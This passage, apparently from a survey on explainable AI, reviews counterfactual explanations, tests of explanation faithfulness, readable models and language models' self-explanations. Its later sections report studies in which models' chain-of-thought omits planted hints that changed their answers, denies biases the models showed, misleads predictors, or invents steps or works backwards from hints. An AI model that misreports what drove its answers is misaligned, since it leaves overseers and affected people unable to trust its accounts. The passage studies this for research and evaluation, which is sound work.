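A person may also need other facts to make use of a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed because of personality tests. Besides knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview, he had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that it did not affect his work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the second claim. In an invented medical example, a model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and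 the counterfactual involves a change to his diet. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. The counterfactual would help him see why the prediction may not fit him if he knew enough medicine to connect his disorder with the model's use of his diet.

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) objects more broadly that counterfactuals cannot connect a statistical inference to a legitimate reason for a decision. Telling an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result does not show that the bank was right to require one. But it does tell her what the requirement is, which she has to know before she can dispute it.

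Wachter and colleagues make a practical case for counterfactuals. A company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person, and a counterfactual shows her which to check first. She does not need to understand the model, and the company reveals little about how it works. Courts may also find counterfactuals attractive, and the EU's highest court has suggested that such information could be suitable.

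Huang and Grote object that the counterfactual is not guaranteed to name the faulty item. In the loan example, a bank that counts how many details change would tell the applicant only that she needed an income of 65. She might never learn that the bank had recorded a missed payment, let alone that the record was wrong. Seeing her whole file would give her a better chance of finding the error, at least with a file as short as hers.

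Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose and test several counterfactuals themselves, which is close to the access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. The applicant could ask what would happen without the missed payment, with no debt, or if she were a man. This makes it harder for the bank to pick only the answers that suit it. But the bank would have to limit the number of queries, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Many people would also not know which questions to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge help them. Employing these case workers would remove much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive.

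## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation that misdescribes the model can lead an applicant to dispute the wrong record, or a developer to fix the wrong fault. Anyone can check an explanation of a four-term loan formula by hand, but a neural network has no known correct explanation to check against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew which inputs mattered to a model, we would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers have proposed many indirect tests instead. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality.

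### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation should change if what the model has learned is destroyed. They studied saliency maps, which colour an image's pixels by how much each one supposedly mattered. In one test, they replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the map after each step. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If the map for a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned real or random diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

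Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero along the way, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every parameter was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated gradients were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones, which someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed.

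Failing the test does not prove that a method ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that the test images typically showed a single object. Even a random network may respond most strongly to that object, so a good method could produce similar maps before and after training. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this test because it highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

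Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) add, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay partly the same when a network's later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the later layers cannot make the lake affect the prediction. They also show mathematically that pure noise gets an excellent score on the test, because two maps of random dots do not resemble each other. Software that printed random numbers next to an applicant's income and debt would pass for the same reason. The test can therefore raise suspicions about a method, but it cannot show that the method's explanations are correct.

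### Removing the inputs that ranked highest

Binder and colleagues also ran a test in which they blurred parts of the image and kept the network unchanged. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients in this test, but worse in the randomisation test.

In a removal test, the analyst removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. Sarpong and Commey describe two common measures. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop after removing the top inputs, which should be large if the explanation is faithful. "Sufficiency" is the drop after keeping only those inputs, which should be small.

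A model needs some value for every input, so "removing" pixels means painting them grey, blurring them or filling in an average. The output may then fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their classifier got 76.7% of intact images right, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new classifier trained on such damaged images got 63.5% right. Evidently, most of the useful information was still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

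Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain the model after each removal, a procedure they call ROAR (remove and retrain). To check it, they created data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not drop much until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

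Retraining creates a new problem, because the retrained model is not the one the explanation describes. Suppose a bank's model relies on income, and rent carries nearly the same information. An explanation that ranks income first is correct, but if an analyst removes income and retrains, the new model can use rent instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and the correct explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and measure accuracy at several stages of removal, since it should drop once all the interchangeable inputs are removed. ROAR also averages over a whole dataset, so a good score is weak evidence that the explanation for one applicant is correct.

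The shape of the blanked-out area can also reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the analyst blanks it out. A retrained classifier can still infer the side from the position of the blank, so the good explanation scores badly. Rong and colleagues fill the blanks so that they are hard to spot. This ranked the methods more consistently and cut computation by 99% by removing the need to retrain. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that simple processing of a finished map, without any knowledge of the model, often improves its score on both tests, because blurry maps score better.

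Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found that common removal tests often failed to distinguish real maps from random ones. In their alternative, an image generator repaints the highlighted area to look like the classifier's second choice, and the explanation scores well if the classifier switches to that choice. This test did distinguish them, but it works only for objects the generator can draw. Cohen and colleagues also report that their ranking of methods agreed better with people's preferences. That agreement is evidence only of plausibility, because a faithful map of a badly trained model might look wrong to people.

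### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also create data in which they know what determines the outcome. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated three datasets of 5,000 cases with 20 inputs each. Only the first five or six inputs matter, and the rest are noise. Each case gets a score for each of three classes and belongs to the class with the highest score, after the addition of a small random error. The datasets differ in how they calculate the scores:

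- Linear: each score is a weighted sum of five inputs.
- Sparse nonlinear: the scores are sin(x₀) + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄ and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃².
- Interaction: the scores are x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

Katakam trained neural networks on these data and compared five attribution methods with the true contributions. One of them, Katakam's own AGOP-IxG, filters out directions in which the model's gradients rarely point across the training data. Each cell of the table gives three averages over four runs: the rank correlation with the true order (1 is perfect), the share of truly important inputs that the method ranked at the top, and the share of attribution that went to noise inputs (0 is perfect).

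| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.895 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.514 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.521 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.801 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.515 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.478 / 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.915 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.423 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.367 / 0.629 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 / 0.685 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.441 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.463 / 0.526 |
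| Input × gradient | 0.521 / 0.643 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.440 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.467 / 0.536 |

Katakam's method came first in seven of the nine comparisons. Of the four established methods, LIME, which fits a linear surrogate, ranked the inputs best on the linear data but worst on the other two datasets, where SHAP did best.

Real data have no known correct explanation, so Katakam used ROAR on census data about income and on records of credit card defaults. The differences between methods almost disappeared, and no method was clearly best. Averaged over removals of up to half the inputs, accuracy ranged from 78.8% to 80.1% on the income data and from 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit data, depending on which method had chosen the inputs to remove. Integrated gradients did best on the income data, where Katakam's method came last, and LIME did best on the credit data.

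The synthetic scores also depend on what Katakam counts as a true contribution, which for the nonlinear data is each input multiplied by the true formula's slope with respect to that input. If the formula is x₂x₃ + x₄, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, Katakam's definition gives each input a third of the credit. Shapley values would split the credit for the product between x₂ and x₃, giving them a quarter each and x₄ half, so even exact Shapley values would lose points. The definition should favour methods that multiply inputs by gradients, although plain input × gradient still did worse than SHAP.

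Another problem is that a network may not follow the true formula. On the two nonlinear datasets, the networks classified every training case correctly, including any that the random error had put in the wrong class. They may have used the noise inputs to memorise those cases. A method that revealed this would be faithful to the network but would score badly. Katakam excluded test cases that the network got wrong, partly because it might have used other inputs for them, but it might also have used other inputs for cases it got right.

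Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring importance on the trained model itself. They use computer-drawn birds made of parts such as beaks, wings and tails. To measure how much a wing contributed, they remove it, fill in the background and record how much the output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered image resembles images the model was trained on. They apply the same method to silhouettes of the birds and to time series that trace their outlines. For tables, they generate about 4 million cases with three inputs and define an input's importance as the change in output when they lower that input by one small step.

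None of the nine methods did consistently well. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, gradients scored 0.98 on tables, integrated gradients 0.64, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. On silhouettes, the six methods tested scored between 0.29 and 0.38. LIME scored lowest of the six but ranked first on a separate measure of how well a map separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. On time series, the best score was 0.52, and Kernel SHAP scored 0.007.

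The score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because the test defines importance as the effect of one small step, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the whole difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, so they would lose points even if they did that perfectly. Testing with a planted cause can show that a method fails on a simple case, but a good score applies only to that kind of data and that definition of importance.

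### When methods disagree

Many people run several explanation methods on the same case and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees mainly compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

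Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of those facts for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same patches (rank correlation of 0.90). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, showed almost no correlation across individual pixels (0.001).

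Some of this disagreement is predictable. On tabular data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with input × gradient, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either in the second. Gradients and SmoothGrad give slopes near the case, while the other two also depend on a reference value. Income can therefore correctly have a positive slope and a negative attribution, as in the loan example. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, and similar methods can agree but share a weakness.

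To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and input × gradient in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, 7 relied on personal rules of thumb, 5 had no clear way to resolve them, and 2 suggested measuring faithfulness or something similar.

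People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition favour plausibility over faithfulness to the model. One participant noticed that input × gradient gave weight only to sensitive inputs such as age and race, and thought the data might be biased. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible might dismiss the only evidence of discrimination.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would reduce confusion for users, but the shared explanation would still need to be tested to see whether it matched the model. Developers can also deliberately build models for which standard explanation methods give inaccurate results.

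### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she reasons that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model. If an explanation is right for 90% of people, an applicant can't tell whether she is among the other 10%. With a readable model, the explanation is the calculation itself. Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. Many different models often perform about equally well on such data, so at least one of them is probably readable.

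The first part of this argument is stronger against surrogate models than against explanations in general. If a bank reruns its model and confirms that an income of 65 would have led to approval, that statement is true even though it doesn't reproduce the rest of the model.

Krishna and colleagues provide some incidental evidence on accuracy, because they trained four kinds of model on two tables of data. The readable model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

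| Accuracy on new cases | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk category | 84% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| German credit risk | 74% | 69% | 75% | 70% |

These results fit Rudin's claim, but both datasets are small. The German test set had 200 borrowers, so the random forest's lead over logistic regression amounts to about two people. In the COMPAS data, the models predicted the risk category that the COMPAS program had assigned, not whether people reoffended. More complex models may gain an advantage on larger tables.

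Readable models can also be more flexible than logistic regression. Mumuni and Mumuni describe generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. Extra income could then affect the prediction a lot for a poor applicant but only a little for a rich one, and a reader could see this on a graph. The basic form could not represent the loan example's extra penalty for having both high debt and a missed payment, so the bank would have to add a term for that combination.

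Rudin's case for readable models is much harder to make for images and language. A linear model for black-and-white images of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 weights, and each weight is uninformative because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. It would also be far less accurate than a neural network on most photographs. One compromise is a concept bottleneck model, which first identifies features that people can name, such as the shape of a beak, and bases its prediction on those. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that building explanations into a model in this way can reduce its accuracy. For language, no readable model comes close to what large language models can do.

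People can also misread readable models. In the loan formula, income has a weight of 1 per thousand and debt a weight of −0.5, so income seems to count twice as much. But analysts often rescale inputs by their typical spread before training. If the spread is 5 for income and 20 for debt, the same formula has weights of 5 and −10, and debt seems to count twice as much. A weight may also reflect something missing from the data. In an example from Mumuni and Mumuni, a model predicts how well a treatment will work, but patients' unrecorded diet or stress may affect the outcome and distort the apparent effect of the recorded inputs.

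Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly readable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. A loan officer who understands a model's whole formula still cannot tell from it that a missed payment on an applicant's file was recorded by mistake.

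## Reasons that language models give for their own answers

Unlike a scoring formula, a large language model can write a reason for its own answer when someone asks for one. Such a reason is called a self-explanation. Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot and asks whether to approve it and why. The chatbot recommends a refusal "because the applicant's debts are high and she recently missed a payment".

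A language model writes an explanation of its own answer the same way it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The explanation reads like a list of attributions in words. An analyst who computes Shapley values, by contrast, runs the model on altered applications and calculates each input's share from the results. The model may write that debt mattered because debt affected its decision, or because people who write about loan refusals usually mention debt.

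Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that real introspection is unlikely because the model has no access to information about how it generated its answer. This may go too far, since a model writing its reason can still draw on its earlier processing of the application. Some information about the true causes could therefore reach the explanation, and experiments can test how much does.

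### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

A model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new word depends on the text so far, so these steps can influence the answer. If the model first writes that the applicant's debts equal her yearly income, that sentence becomes part of the text it uses to decide. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but may still correctly describe what did.

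Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is not necessarily faithful, because the model might have given the same answer without it. To test this, Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

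Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before answering. A user may see all of it, a summary or only the final answer, and these can give different impressions of what influenced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for a reason can also change the answer. If a bank uses one prompt to get decisions and another to get reasons, the second prompt might have led to a different decision.

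### Planting a hint

To find out whether a written reason leaves something out, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues supplied a known influence by adding cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

Anthropic used the same design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude from the research on such reasoning that people should not treat it as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

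Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. For influenced cases, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning and judges whether it relied on the hint openly.

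This produced 10,276 influenced cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters each had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young also measured acknowledgment a second way, by searching the reasoning for telltale words and giving unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The two methods often gave different results.

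| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

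The gap is largest for the professor hint. The word search counted any reasoning that said what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on that belief. A model might mention the professor and then write an argument that appears to reach the same answer independently. Young (2026) argues in a companion paper on the same cases that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model.

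Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate Anthropic had reported. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have been updated between the two studies. The results show that reasoning often omits an influence, but they do not establish a general rate.

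Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. A simple word search found hints mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the final answer did.

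Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompts asked the models to choose an option, not to list what had influenced them. A short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. The gap still matters if a bank shows applicants only the final text.

### Whether an omission makes a reason unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's calculations are spread over many parts of a network, so any short account has to leave something out. When they allowed models more computation for writing their reasoning, the models mentioned the hint as much as 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never refers to it. For example, a professor's supposed opinion might lead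 the model to write a different argument and so reach a different answer. The argument would be a real cause of the answer, but a reader would not know that the opinion had prompted it.

An incomplete reason can harm the person affected as much as a false one, for instance if it accurately describes an applicant's debts but omits that her surname also counted against her.

Another difficulty is that planted hints usually point to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, experiments with misleading hints may overstate how often models mention what influenced their ordinary, correct answers.

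*Value Leakage* (2026) examines an influence that nobody planted, testing whether a model's own values affect its answers on tasks where they should not. Claude Opus 4.8 gave biased answers on several tasks. On one of these, which involved a bet and a donation, its full reasoning almost always contained a denial of bias and never an admission. The reasoning usually included a resolution to be honest or to ignore the irrelevant factor. Summaries of the reasoning were sometimes less definite, so someone who read the full text would have been more strongly reassured than someone who read a summary, without having better reason to be.

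### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint experiments work only if the hints change answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hints will change fewer answers as models improve, and they quote Anthropic's admission in 2025 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers in the models Young tested, but a test that does not depend on tricking the model would be more widely useful.

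Mayne and colleagues start from simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs on related cases. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, and this is true, readers should be better at predicting its diagnosis for a similar but younger patient. The test has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second language model, the predictor, sees the question and answer, along with a similar question. It predicts how the first model will answer the similar question.
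3. The predictor makes the prediction again after reading the explanation.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictor models. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The moral dilemmas needed separate treatment. In the other six datasets, both questions in a pair came from existing records that differed in at most two details. This avoids the implausible patients that changing details at random can create.

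An improvement in accuracy is harder to achieve when the predictor is already accurate. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest one possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A value of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

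All 18 models had positive scores, between 11% and 37%, and the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These are net figures. In the example above, the explanations might have corrected 9 of the 30 wrong predictions in every 100 and made no correct ones wrong, or they might have corrected 14 and made 5 correct ones wrong. The NSG would be the same, but the second case would be worse for the five people whose predictions became wrong.

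Models are hard to predict partly because they sometimes answer the same question differently. For two models, Mayne and colleagues estimated the best score a predictor could get if it always knew the model's most likely answer. That score was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, but both models actually scored about 35%, so inconsistent answers explain only a minor part of the shortfall.

### Whether models know something special about themselves

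A sensible explanation could help a predictor even if it contained no information about the model's calculations. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family that gave the answers | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
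| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models consistently explained their own answers better than other models did, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have self-knowledge that outsiders lack. The Gemma models had this advantage even though they do not write a chain of thought before answering, so it does not come only from a model's access to its own chain of thought.

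However, the other models' explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Those models had no access to what happened inside the one that answered, so most of the benefit must come from something else, possibly common knowledge about which details matter in a diagnosis or an income estimate. A self-explanation can therefore help people predict a model mostly by giving the reasons that any competent model would give.

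Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of special self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two models on the same data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect one of them. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. Both models were small (8 billion parameters) and answered yes-or-no questions instead of writing explanations, so the result does not directly contradict the small advantage in the table.

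### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, the same principle still implied continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle is respectable and doesn't mention gender, so a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to be suspicious.

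Explanations of moral dilemmas were the least informative, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. In the income task, a change in education or occupation made an explanation more likely to mislead, but a change in race, sex or age did not. This does not fit well with the idea that models conceal socially sensitive reasons, which the low score for moral dilemmas might suggest. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant details. They add that their test covers situations without an obvious incentive to misreport, so it cannot show what a model would write if it had one.

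### Predictions by people

The predictors in that study were language models, but people read most explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 volunteers. They saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a modified question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

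Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 0.05. With 700 predictions, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing each question a second time may have contributed, but the explanations seem to have made people feel much better informed than they were.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. They were less useful when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not discussed. Sometimes a convincing detail led participants to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

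Language models that made the same kind of prediction benefited far more. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The gains were similar whether the models read reasoning written before the answer or an explanation written after it. On the questions that people had also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore overstate how much an explanation would help a loan applicant. But GPT-4 is an old model and the two studies used different questions, so their results for people and machines can't be compared directly.

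### Asking what would change the answer

A user can also ask the model for a counterfactual explanation, such as what changes to an application would lead the model to approve it. The user can then check the explanation by submitting the altered application, which a general reason does not allow.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims for ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each model first classified a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible, with the aim of changing its own classification. Finally, it classified the edited version, and the researchers counted how often the classification had changed.

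Larger models succeeded more often. After accounting for the task, model family and prompt, the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits were also more likely to affect words that human annotators had marked as important. The models tested came from older families and had at most slightly more than 70 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue at that rate in current models.

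The researchers also tried telling the models to identify the main reasons for their answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and matched the human annotations better, but changed the classification less often. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful. A company that chose its prompt by asking customers which explanations they preferred could likewise choose one that makes the explanations less faithful.

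As with other counterfactuals, a successful edit does not rule out that a smaller or different change would also have worked.

Karvonen and colleagues do not rely on the model to suggest the right change. In their method, a separate AI agent looks for unexpected answers, proposes causes and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts. One case involved Gemma-3-27B and a short piece of code:

- The code contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which adds a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 to min.
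- For randomNum(10, 2), the possible results are therefore 2 to 11, but Gemma stated that they were 2 to 9.
- It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30.

The names "max" and "min" had evidently misled the model. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars. The agent's written conclusion can still be partly wrong, but the counts do not depend on that conclusion because they come from real outputs. The method works only when someone has access to the model and can change the suspected cause without changing much else.

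Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own answers. This improved the models' predictions, even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. They trained models to write open-ended explanations as well. These explanations helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

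### Tracing one answer inside the model

Researchers can compare a stated reason with the calculations that produced the answer. In circuit tracing, they break the calculations for one prompt down into parts that people can interpret:

1. They run the prompt and record the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce.
2. They replace parts of the network with a surrogate model that represents these activations as a small number of active "features". Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as Texas.
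3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, by multiplying its activation by its influence on the next one. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.
4. They group related features and describe what they represent. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step.
5. They change a feature inside the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

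Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of the last step. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answered "Austin", and the graph included features for Texas. When the researchers replaced those with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude had used the state as an intermediate step.

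The same research compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 with its internal calculations (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The model used two paths at once, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to work out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

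The school method also gives 95, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mismatch. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from text written by people but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, Claude could give the false explanation without intending to deceive.

In other answers, Claude's stated reasoning matched its internal steps on an easy problem but was sometimes invented on a hard one. For the easy problem, which involved the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step that Claude described. When Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they sometimes found no trace of a calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there.

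Tracing can also be unfaithful, because it relies on a surrogate that can differ from the real model. Even for short prompts, it captured only part of the computation, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. In 2025, people needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies tracing to selected parts of a longer chain of thought to look for steps that do not match the internal calculations.

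### Turning internal states into text

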